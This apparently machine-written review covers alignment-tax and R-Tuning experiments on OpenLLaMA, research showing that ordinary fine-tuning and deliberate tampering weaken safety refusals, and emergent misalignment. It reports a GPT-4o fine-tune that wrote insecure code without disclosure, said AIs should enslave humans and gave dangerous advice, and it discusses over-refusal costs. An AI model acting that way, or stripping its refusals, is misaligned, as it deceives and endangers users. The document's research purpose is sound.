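In 2023, two groups of researchers used OpenLLaMA 3B to study how further training changes a model's abilities. Yong Lin and colleagues measured how much a model forgets when RLHF trains it to be helpful and harmless. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained models to say when they do not know an answer. Lin and Shizhe Diao worked on both projects, which used LMFlow, a fine-tuning toolkit that Diao helped write. Lin's experiment needed a model whose pretraining data was public. In R-Tuning, OpenLLaMA was the smallest of three models, and including it made one of the conclusions hard to trust.

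### The alignment tax and the choice of model

The alignment tax is the loss of a model's existing abilities when developers train it to follow human preferences. OpenAI reported a significant tax when it made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A large tax would give developers a reason to do less alignment training. Lin and colleagues treat the tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.

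They said they chose OpenLLaMA 3B because it was cheap to train and its pretraining data was public. Full fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 48 GB of memory, so unlike a 7-billion-parameter model, it fits on one 80 GB GPU. The saving mattered because they had to repeat some of the training many times. Training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, often collapsed partway through, and the model would suddenly refuse to answer or stop mid-sentence. They needed more than 20 runs to find settings that avoided this.

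Public data mattered for one test, which mixed pretraining text back into the alignment training. The paper lists the pretraining data as 1.2 trillion tokens, the size of RedPajama, so the model was presumably the first OpenLLaMA 3B and not v2.

### Training for reward and testing for forgetting

Lin and colleagues first trained OpenLLaMA for one pass on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They used the resulting instruction-tuned model, θ₀, as the baseline for all comparisons. Their measure of the alignment tax therefore includes what the model lost during RLHF but not what it lost during instruction tuning.

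They then trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a collection of human comparisons between answers. For the main experiment they used rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method than PPO:

1. The current model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, or 65,536 answers in all.
2. The reward model scores every answer, and the program keeps the best one for each prompt.
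3. The researchers fine-tune the current model on the 2,048 answers that remain, with the same loss as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
4. The updated model starts again at step 1.

The best of 32 answers usually scores well above the model's average, so training on the best answers raises that average for the next round. Over ten rounds, the model generates about 655,000 answers and trains on 20,480 of them.

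Throughout training, Lin and colleagues tested abilities that the reward model does not measure. They tested common sense with both ARC tests, PIQA (everyday physical problems) and RACE (English exams for school pupils). They used SQuAD and DROP to test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. To test translation, they had the model translate French sentences from WMT 2014 into English.

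According to tianpan.co's *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which restates the results, the reward rose from 0.16 to 0.35 while scores fell by 16 F1 points on SQuAD, 17 F1 points on DROP and 5.7 BLEU points on translation. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, and BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

A diagram by Lin and colleagues gives different figures for the trade-off, with a 56% gain in helpfulness and losses of 5% in common sense, 15% in comprehension and 45% in translation. These cannot all be percentage changes over the same run, because a 16-point fall in comprehension would be a 15% loss only if the starting F1 score were 107, and the maximum is 100. Both sets of figures show large losses in reading and translation, but the loss in common sense is much smaller in the diagram.

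Some of the fall in reading scores may reflect a change of style. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model, after conversational training, answers "It was Paris". One of the three words matches, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 0.5, although the answer is correct. A conversational style affects scores less on the common sense tests, which are multiple-choice, and those scores fell the least. Lin and colleagues interpret the whole decline as forgetting. A fairer test would also have checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the output.

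### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

The remedy that worked best in these experiments is also very simple. Lin and colleagues took the model before RLHF, θ₀, and the model after it, θ, and averaged each pair of corresponding weights:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

If a weight is 0.20 before RLHF and 0.60 after it, averaging with α = 0.5 gives 0.40, and α = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28. Setting α to 0 gives the model before RLHF, and setting it to 1 gives the model after RLHF. Averaging needs no further training, so a researcher can try many values of α in an afternoon.

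Averaging θ and θ₀ produces a working network because θ is a modified copy of θ₀, so the same weight plays a similar role in both. Averaging LLaMA 7B with OpenLLaMA 7B in this way would probably produce gibberish, since the two models came from separate training runs.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with the usual ways of limiting forgetting:

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
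|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses the model from before the end of RLHF | After 2, 4, 6 and 8 of 10 rounds |
| Weight penalties | Add a cost for moving weights away from θ₀ | Five strengths for each of two penalties |
| LoRA | Trains only small added matrices | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Keeps the model's predictions close to those of θ₀ | Three strengths |
| Reward penalty (PPO only) | Lowers the reward as the model's answers drift from those of θ₀ | Three strengths |

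All of these methods preserved more of the old abilities only by giving up reward. Averaging gave the best trade-off overall, usually keeping more ability at a given level of reward. For the weight penalties, LoRA and distillation, Lin and colleagues first ran rejection sampling until the reward settled, then retrained θ₀ on the best answers collected during that run. This made the comparison fairer, because differences in the answers each method generated could not affect the result.

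It is less clear how much averaging the weights lowers reward. Lin and colleagues report that α = 0.2 reduced the tax with no loss of alignment performance. By their own formula, that model keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made, so it is surprising that it kept all of the reward. In that test, they may have used α for the share of the earlier weights instead. In 2024, *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* reported, as one would expect, that mixing in the earlier weights reduces the tax but loses some reward.

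### Different ratios for different layers

OpenLLaMA 3B has 26 layers. Lin and colleagues divided them into an input part (layers 1–8), a middle part (9–17) and an output part (18–26), then averaged the weights of one part at a time and kept the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging the input part raised both the reward and the ability scores in models trained with rejection sampling, PPO and DPO.

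Their explanation is that early layers compute basic features that every task needs, such as word meanings. The models before and after RLHF have learned somewhat different features, and the averaged model can use both sets, so it is less likely to fail when one feature is misleading. Averaging does not have this benefit when two tasks share no features. They prove this for a simplified model with a single layer of features, so it is only a plausible explanation for real transformers.

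In the full method, which Lin and colleagues call heterogeneous model averaging, each of the three parts of the layers gets its own ratio, but the mean of the ratios must stay at a chosen value. With a mean of 0.4, the ratios might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. They collected about 2,000 high-reward answers and searched for the ratios that made those answers most probable. This improved on plain averaging. Dividing the layers into six or nine parts worked slightly less well than three. The extra ratios raised reward further but reduced reading comprehension, which they attribute to overfitting.

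The search uses no examples of the abilities it is meant to protect. An existing method, AdaMerging, chooses a ratio for each of the 26 layers from labelled examples of one task. When Lin and colleagues gave it reading comprehension examples, the merged model did poorly on common sense. Nobody can collect examples of everything a language model can do, so a method that protects only the abilities covered by its examples will miss some.

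### Replaying the pretraining data

Experience replay, an old method for reducing forgetting, mixes some of the earlier training data into the new training. OpenAI tried it with InstructGPT. Outside researchers can do the same only if they have the model's pretraining data. Meta did not release LLaMA's, so they could not have used LLaMA for this test.

Lin and colleagues drew text uniformly at random from OpenLLaMA's pretraining data and added it to the alignment training. In principle, the training then maximises

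average reward + λ × average log-probability of the replayed text

In practice, they set λ by changing how much replay text they added. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, so λ = 0.25 meant replaying 100 million tokens and λ = 4 meant replaying 1.6 billion. They also tried 0.5, 1 and 2. At λ = 4, the model trained on five times as many tokens as it would have without replay.

Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since replay had the help of real pretraining data and averaging had none. They suggest that the sample was too small to cover everything the model had learned, and say that even the largest one contained only about 0.03% of the pretraining data. This looks like a slip, because 0.03% is the share for 400 million tokens:

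1.6 billion ÷ 1.2 trillion = 0.13%

The argument still holds after the correction, since 0.13% is still very little. It also fits the translation result, because RedPajama is mostly English, so a random sample contains little French and even less French alongside its English translation. A sample with more French might have done better, but the researchers would then have had to decide in advance which abilities to preserve, the same weakness they found in AdaMerging.

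Someone could still repeat this test. RedPajama no longer includes the Books3 collection, but book data made up only about 2% of RedPajama's tokens, so a random sample of the remaining text should be nearly equivalent to one from the original dataset.

### The check on Mistral-7B

Lin and colleagues then tested averaging on a larger open-weight model, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI. Instead of running RLHF again, they averaged two published checkpoints at six values of α from 0 to 1. One was an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and the other was Zephyr-7B-β, which a team at Hugging Face had trained from that version with DPO. They measured the helpfulness of the results with a separate preference model and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares answers. Averaging again gave a good trade-off between helpfulness and forgetting, and using separate ratios for different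 layers improved it.

This is useful evidence that the effect of averaging is not specific to OpenLLaMA, but it comes from only one pair of checkpoints and one training method. The researchers could not repeat the replay test because Mistral AI has not published its pretraining data, so the finding that averaging beats replay is still based on a single 3-billion-parameter model.

### Training a model to say it does not know

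Zhang and colleagues addressed a flaw in ordinary instruction tuning. The training data gives an answer to every question, including questions about facts the model never learned in pretraining. This teaches the model to always give an answer, which encourages it to make things up.

R-Tuning adds a label to each training question. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ask the model every question in the training set. Questions it answers correctly go into the "certain" set, and the rest go into the "uncertain" set. The researchers then write out each question with its correct answer and add "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. Fine-tuning on this text teaches the model the answers and which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Because the labels depend on which questions a model answers correctly, each starting checkpoint needs its own training set.

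The researchers tested the result on questions that have no correct answer. These are the refusal rates for OpenLLaMA 3B:

| Test | Questions | R-Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 2,365 with a false premise, such as why mice can catch cats | 87.3% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| NEC | 2,078 about invented things, such as the lifespan of a made-up animal | 95.7% | 1.0% | 7.3% |
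| SelfAware | 1,032 that nobody can answer | 91.0% | 5.2% | 18.9% |

The prompts for the models without R-Tuning told them that they could decline, but they rarely did.

High refusal rates on these tests are easy to get, however, since a model that always said "I am unsure" would score 100%. Answerable questions show what the refusals cost. Zhang and colleagues report this for a variant in which a phrase such as "The answer is unknown" replaces the correct answer to every uncertain question. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions about people and places, OpenLLaMA 3B trained this way answered 44.7% of the questions and got 82.8% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning it answered all of them and got 60.6% right. As shares of all the questions:

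| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, replacement variant | 37.0% | 7.7% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.6% | 39.4% | 0% |

The model gave four fifths fewer wrong answers, but also more than a third fewer right ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

R-Tuning failed with OpenLLaMA on MMLU because the method needs a starting checkpoint with at least some knowledge of the material. Before R-Tuning, the model got 21% of the questions right, while guessing among four options gives 25%. The "certain" set must therefore have consisted largely of lucky guesses, so its labels carried almost no information about what the model knew. After training with the replacement variant, the model answered 5.8% of the questions and got 22% of those right.

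Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling the questions without the correct answers. They asked the model each question ten times and measured how much its answers varied, using the entropy

u = − Σⱼ p(aⱼ) ln p(aⱼ)

where p(aⱼ) is the share of the ten replies that gave answer aⱼ. Ten identical replies give u = 0, and seven of one answer with three of another give 0.61. The half of the questions with the highest entropy got the "unsure" label. This worked about as well as the original labels and often better. On ParaRel, the average gap between OpenLLaMA 3B's stated confidence and its real accuracy was 0.018, against 0.255 for an ordinarily fine-tuned model whose confidence came from how often its ten answers agreed.

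### Model size mixed up with training data

Zhang and colleagues ran R-Tuning on OpenLLaMA-3B and on the 7B and 13B versions of Meta's original LLaMA, and concluded that it works better as models grow. They call refusal an emergent ability, one that appears only once models are large enough. But the step from 3B to 7B changes the training data, the tokenizer and the training team as well as the size.

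| Refusal rate with R-Tuning | FalseQA | NEC | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 87.3% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| LLaMA 7B | 96.6% | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| LLaMA 13B | 95.9% | 98.2% | 96.6% |

Refusal rises by 3.5 to 9.3 points from the 3B model to the 7B model, which also belongs to a different model family. Between 7B and 13B, where only the size changes, it moves by −0.7, −1.0 and +1.2 points. With the replacement variant, the 3B model refuses slightly more often than the 7B model on all three tests. These refusal rates provide no evidence that size matters.

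Zhang and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs but do not say whether they turned off OpenLLaMA's faulty fast tokenizer, which could explain part of the difference.

Average precision gives better evidence of an effect of model size. This measure ranks a model's answers by confidence and is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. If two of three answers are right, average precision is 1 when the wrong one ranks last and 0.58 when it ranks first. From LLaMA 7B to 13B, average precision on the MMLU questions most like the training data rose from 59.1 to 68.9 with R-Tuning but fell from 58.2 to 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Both models are from the same family, so the extra benefit at 13B could well be an effect of size.

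That pattern does not hold when the researchers train on five data sets at once. R-Tuning then beats ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 points at 3B, 0.2 at 7B and 4.3 at 13B across six tests. Three models are too few to show a trend when the 7B result does not fit it.

R-Tuning could have separated the effect of model size from that of training data by running the experiment on all three sizes of OpenLLaMA, which Geng and Liu had released before the paper appeared. Even adding only OpenLLaMA 7B would have allowed a comparison with LLaMA 7B, showing how much the change of family matters at a fixed size.

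### What later work found

Both experiments used models that are small and weak by current standards, so their figures are a poor guide to current systems. The website tianpan.co nevertheless cites the OpenLLaMA losses to support its claim that every team with a product built on language models is subject to the alignment tax. Results from a 3-billion-parameter model from 2023 cannot establish that, because the model's abilities were fragile to begin with and developers have since changed their alignment methods.

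*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented at ICLR 2026, observes that reinforcement learning for safety still often makes models forget general abilities. Its method acts during training, whereas Lin and colleagues repaired the model afterwards. At each step, it removes the part of the safety update that would interfere with general tasks. For example, if the safety update is (3, 4) and general tasks depend only on the first number, the method applies (0, 4). Researchers must still choose some tasks to represent general ability, so the method could miss abilities outside that choice, as AdaMerging did.

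Training models to abstain has also remained difficult. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested 20 models on questions without a definite answer and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. In the same year, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that models keep guessing because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Under that rule, R-Tuning's replacement variant lowers OpenLLaMA's ParaRel score from 60.6 to 37.0, even though the model gives far fewer false answers.

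## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

Training an aligned model for new abilities can make it less safe. For instance, a company might fine-tune a chat model on harmless examples of its own work and find that the model now answers dangerous requests it used to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this happens even with popular instruction datasets.

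"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (Qi et al., 2023) reports on fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees. The Llama model was also fine-tuned on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching models to discuss images. The safety test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers got a 5, the most harmful rating.

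| Model | Training data | Before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the Llama model's count of fully harmful answers from 1 to 53 out of 330. Qi and colleagues had followed Meta's recommended training settings, so carelessness does not explain the result. In every combination of model and data, the fine-tuned models complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. The developers' safety training may have covered these subjects less well, though the pretraining text could also be responsible.

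### Why refusals might be fragile

One explanation is that refusal depends on a small change to the base model, which later training easily disturbs. In support of this, Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama-2's chat and base models differed mostly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful request. When the researchers started the base model's answer with the opening words of a refusal, it usually continued the refusal, and its answers were nearly as safe as the chat model's.

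Han and Takahashi measured an 18.3% difference in weights between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Most public fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned version differed from it by less than 4%. They also compared each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts, with that of its parent. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are the same. A programming model called Sushi-Coder had a cosine of 0.97 but still lost 13.5 points of safety. Across 12 fine-tunes, the rank correlation between this cosine and the overall loss of quality was only −0.23. A shift in the refusal direction is a poor guide to when fine-tuning will weaken refusals.

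A second explanation is catastrophic forgetting, which Lin and colleagues blamed for the alignment tax. Training on Alpaca gives the model no practice at refusing, so it forgets how to refuse, as it might forget any other skill missing from the data. Qi and colleagues suggested this, and also that being helpful and being harmless conflict. Nearly every example in Alpaca shows an assistant doing what the user asked, so the model may learn to always comply.

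They did not test these explanations against each other, but one of their experiments bears on forgetting. They mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of fully harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, but never returned to the original 5.5%. This method resembles experience replay. However, OpenAI's own safety data is private, so the examples came from another research group and may have taught the model to refuse from scratch instead of reminding it.

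### Repeating the same fine-tuning run

In those figures, 500 refusals work better than 1,000 by only eight answers out of 330, and a repeat of the experiment might reverse the difference. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much such results vary when nothing important has changed. They work at Canada's National Research Council and did the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

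They used LoRA to fine-tune two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and on a random part of Alpaca. Both data sets had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. For each of the four combinations they ran the training five times and changed only the random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the examples. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data:

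2 models × 2 data sets × 5 seeds × 5 passes = 100 checkpoints

The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests, in 44 categories, that a safe model should refuse. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfils, according to a separate judge model. Fraser and colleagues ran the test at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and at 0.7, where it sometimes picks a less probable one.

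Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. Scores varied most for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, tested at temperature 0.7. Its five scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

Part of that spread comes from the test itself. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same checkpoint five times at temperature 0.7, the scores varied between runs, more so for fine-tuned models than for the models they started from. When asked for a cruel message about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama scolded the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

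Chance can also change the answers to simple questions about method. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference for Mistral. Longer training either raised harmfulness or left it about the same, whereas Qi and colleagues had seen a slight fall. With single runs on different models, nobody can tell whether the two studies really disagree.

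Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and its harmfulness score fell. OpenAI's service ran its own safety evaluation before releasing each fine-tuned model, and probably applied other safeguards that customers cannot see, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning itself. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the benchmark, which they then had to drop. Researchers who fine-tune downloaded weights avoid both the provider's hidden safeguards and its limits on what they can test.

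### What the spread does to a single-run result

Suppose a paper proposes a safer way to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, but the method has no effect. The researchers train one model the ordinary way and one with their method. If the random seeds happen to give the first a harmfulness score of 0.82 and the second 0.73, they will report that their method cut harmful answers by 11%. If the seeds had been swapped, they would probably have dropped the idea.

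A rough calculation shows how often this could happen. The range of five values from a normal distribution is about 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation of

0.09 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 0.039

The difference between two single runs varies more than either run does. Its standard deviation is 0.039 × √2 ≈ 0.055, so a method with no effect would appear to help by more than 5.5 points about one time in six. To conclude at the usual 95% confidence level that an effect is real, the researchers would need a difference of about 11 points. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.055 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.025, and a difference of 5 or 6 points would be enough.

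These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since 0.09 was the widest spread in the study and five runs give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation. But many papers on safer fine-tuning report improvements of a few points, which are weak evidence without repeated runs.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the training data or the mechanics of fine-tuning made the model more harmful. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but had Llama-3.2-1B write the answers, then fine-tuned the same model on them, again with five seeds. Harmfulness stayed far below the level produced by the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it was lower after one pass than before training, and ended slightly higher than before training. LoRA and the compressed number format they used therefore cannot be the main cause.

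They take this as a sign that new content drives the loss, which fits the forgetting explanation. However, training on a model's own answers should change very little. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. A training example with "yes" pushes the score for "yes" up in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and an example with "no" pushes it down in proportion to 0.7. If the examples come from the model itself, the average push is

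0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

So the test confirms that a model keeps its behaviour when it has almost nothing to learn, but it does not show how learning something new affects refusals.

It is also unclear whether the two models had much refusal training to lose. Fraser and colleagues describe both as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the pretrained versions, which would have had little. A base model can look safe because it answers a harmful request with irrelevant text. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found this with Mistral-7B in *TamperBench*. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the base version scored 0.31 and the instruction-tuned version 0.64, and they attribute the difference to the base model's poor grasp of instructions.

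Training on Dolly would then have raised harmfulness by teaching the models to answer requests in general, including harmful ones. Training on the models' own answers would not have taught them this, so this explanation fits the test as well as forgetting does. Repeating the experiment starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would help show which explanation is right. The finding about seeds holds either way, though the spread might differ in size for a model with real safety training.

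### A common test for many models

Even with repeated runs, two studies are hard to compare if they use different data, judges and training settings. TamperBench is a set of programs that applies the same procedure to any open-weight model. It covers both deliberate tampering and harmless fine-tuning that weakens safety by accident. Hossain and colleagues used it on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

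For each model and kind of training, the procedure tries 40 configurations and reports the most harmful result. StrongREJECT provides the safety score by rating how far an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. The procedure tests capability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and rejects any configuration that lowers this score by more than a tenth of its starting value. A model that starts at 45% can fall to 40.5%, about 25 fewer correct answers, without being rejected.

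Without that limit, the procedure would select broken models. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model refuses very little, but its answers would not be much use to a criminal.

Harmless fine-tuning raised the harmfulness scores with little loss of capability, which confirms on newer models what Qi and colleagues had found. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of training. Deliberate tampering raised it far more, to an average of 0.85, and each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one form of tampering.

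The scores for harmless training are the highest from 40 configurations, so they represent a bad case. Even if all 40 were equally harmful and differed only by chance, the highest score would be expected to be about two standard deviations above the average. A developer who fine-tunes once with ordinary settings will usually weaken the model's refusals less.

In Qwen3, the instruction-tuned models ended up less harmful than the base models at all four sizes. At 4 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned model averaged 0.76 over the malicious tests and the base model 0.84. In Llama 3, the instruction-tuned models ended up more harmful than the base models, clearly so at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues looked at the separate parts of the score and found that the base and instruction-tuned Llama models refused about equally often, but the instruction-tuned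 ones wrote better answers to harmful requests. Testing only one of these families could easily have led to a general claim about post-training that was wrong for the other.

### Fine-tunes that people have shared

Laboratory experiments use a few well-known data sets, but Han and Takahashi tested published models that people had fine-tuned for their own purposes. They scored each model on 15 benchmarks and compared it with the instruction-tuned model of the same family. The table shows eight models made for ordinary purposes. A minus sign means a worse score than the instruction-tuned model, and the last column measures how readily a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

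| Fine-tune | Family | Purpose | Safety | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-FC | Llama-3.2-1B | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama-3.2-1B | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | Following instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| CyberXP Agent | Llama-3.2-1B | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| code-instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | Programming | −3.1 | +12.6 |
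| Sushi-Coder | Qwen3-1.7B | Programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| DynaGuard | Qwen3-1.7B | Screening other models' text | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen3-1.7B | Calling software functions | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Safety fell in five of the eight models and rose in three. It rose most in Qwen3-1.7B-FC, but that model's willingness to answer harmless requests fell by even more, so it had become more reluctant in general. The purpose of the fine-tuning predicts little about how safety changes. The two Llama models for calling functions come from the same developer, yet one's score for resisting requests for help with cyberattacks fell 4.9 points and the other's rose 4.3.

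The average safety loss of 4.9 points for the whole Llama group includes the pretrained model and Aegis-SFT-DPO, which probably started from it. The weights of code-instruct also differ from the instruction-tuned model's by 18.3%, so it probably has the same origin. Without these three, the average loss is

(1.1 + 5.7 + 1.9 − 6.2 + 2.0) ÷ 5 = 0.9 points

The model behind the 1.9 figure hardly differs from its parent, even though its maker set out to remove its refusals, which suggests that the test misses a lot. Larger models show no consistent loss either. Average safety rose by 1.4 points across four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.3 points across four of Qwen3.5-27B.

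Han and Takahashi chose only models with informative descriptions and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the averages do not estimate how often public fine-tunes lose safety. The results do show that a buyer cannot know whether a fine-tune is as safe as its parent without testing it.

### Rules for measuring a loss of safety

A study that compares training methods needs several seeds for each method. When money is short, Fraser and colleagues would often rather see five runs of one model than one run each of five models. That is right for a claim about one model. But Llama and Qwen gave opposite results, so a general claim also needs a second model family, even if this means training smaller models.

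Researchers should run the same test, with the same number of repeats, on the starting checkpoint and the fine-tuned model. If they did not do the fine-tuning themselves, they should first check that they have the right starting checkpoint, which they can do quickly by comparing the weights. This comparison would have shown that code-instruct in Han and Takahashi's panel was probably being measured against the wrong model.

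The chat template, which marks where the user's request begins and ends, and any standing instruction to the model have to stay the same before and after fine-tuning. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama-2-chat kept much more of its safety if they left a safety instruction out of the fine-tuning data and added it only when using the model. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same instruction to refuse unsafe requests. This makes the comparison fair, but the models may behave worse with the templates their makers intended.

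The judge used to label answers can affect safety results as much as the model being tested. Han and Takahashi had three language models give each answer one of two labels, and took the majority. All three agreed on 22.4% of about 276,000 answers, less than the 25% expected from coin flips. The choice of judge also determined whether a patch that Han and Takahashi had designed to restore refusals appeared to work. In the Llama-3.2-1B group, the patch raised safety by 8.5 points according to the majority and by 12.1 according to the Qwen judge, but lowered it by 0.1 according to the other two judges. Studies should therefore use the same judge or panel throughout and have people check a sample of its labels.

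A safety score also needs a capability score beside it, because many judges count anything short of a clear refusal as compliance. One of the fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B answered a harmful request with a long string of punctuation marks, and the judges recorded a successful attack. But the capability test must suit the model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 16.9 out of 100 on Han and Takahashi's average of two tests, one of which was MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A score that low has little room to fall, so a further drop reveals almost nothing about what fine-tuning did to the model.

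## Emergent misalignment, repeated on open models

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. When users asked harmless questions, the resulting model also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said that AIs should enslave humans, though the training data covered none of these subjects. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of GPT-4o, so they had to reproduce the effect on open-weight models to find its cause. The same training data had much less effect on most of those models.

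### Training GPT-4o on insecure code

Each of the 6,000 training examples is a request for Python code followed by an answer with a security flaw that the assistant does not mention. The code might insert a website visitor's text directly into a database command, which lets an attacker run their own commands. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on these examples in a single pass. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

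The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

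The rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues had picked these eight because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate had been only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the eight questions gave a rate of 7.5%, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. So the effect is real, but this rate is well under half the original. The judge, the training settings or chance could explain the difference.

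Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on three control data sets:

| Training data | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Secure code | Almost none |
| The same insecure code, but requested for an educational purpose | Almost none |
| Chat data in which 2% of answers comply with a harmful request | Few, although the model complied with many more harmful requests |

The educational data contains the same flawed code, so the code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention matters, since it deceives the user only in the original data. The chat data shows that a model can lose its refusals without becoming hostile. A model can also become hostile while keeping its refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, only 0.9 points less than the version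 trained on secure code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data, which had served as a control, gave misaligned answers when the question mentioned an educational purpose. The eight questions had not revealed this because none of them resembled the training data.

*Nature* published the original study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

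### The first attempts on open models

Betley and colleagues also used LoRA to train four open-weight models on the insecure code: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and two versions of Mistral Small. The effect was weaker in all four than in GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct behaved most like GPT-4o, but Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later found that only 6% of its answers were misaligned and only 67% were coherent. With so many incoherent answers, it is hard to tell whether training changed the model's behaviour or just damaged the model.

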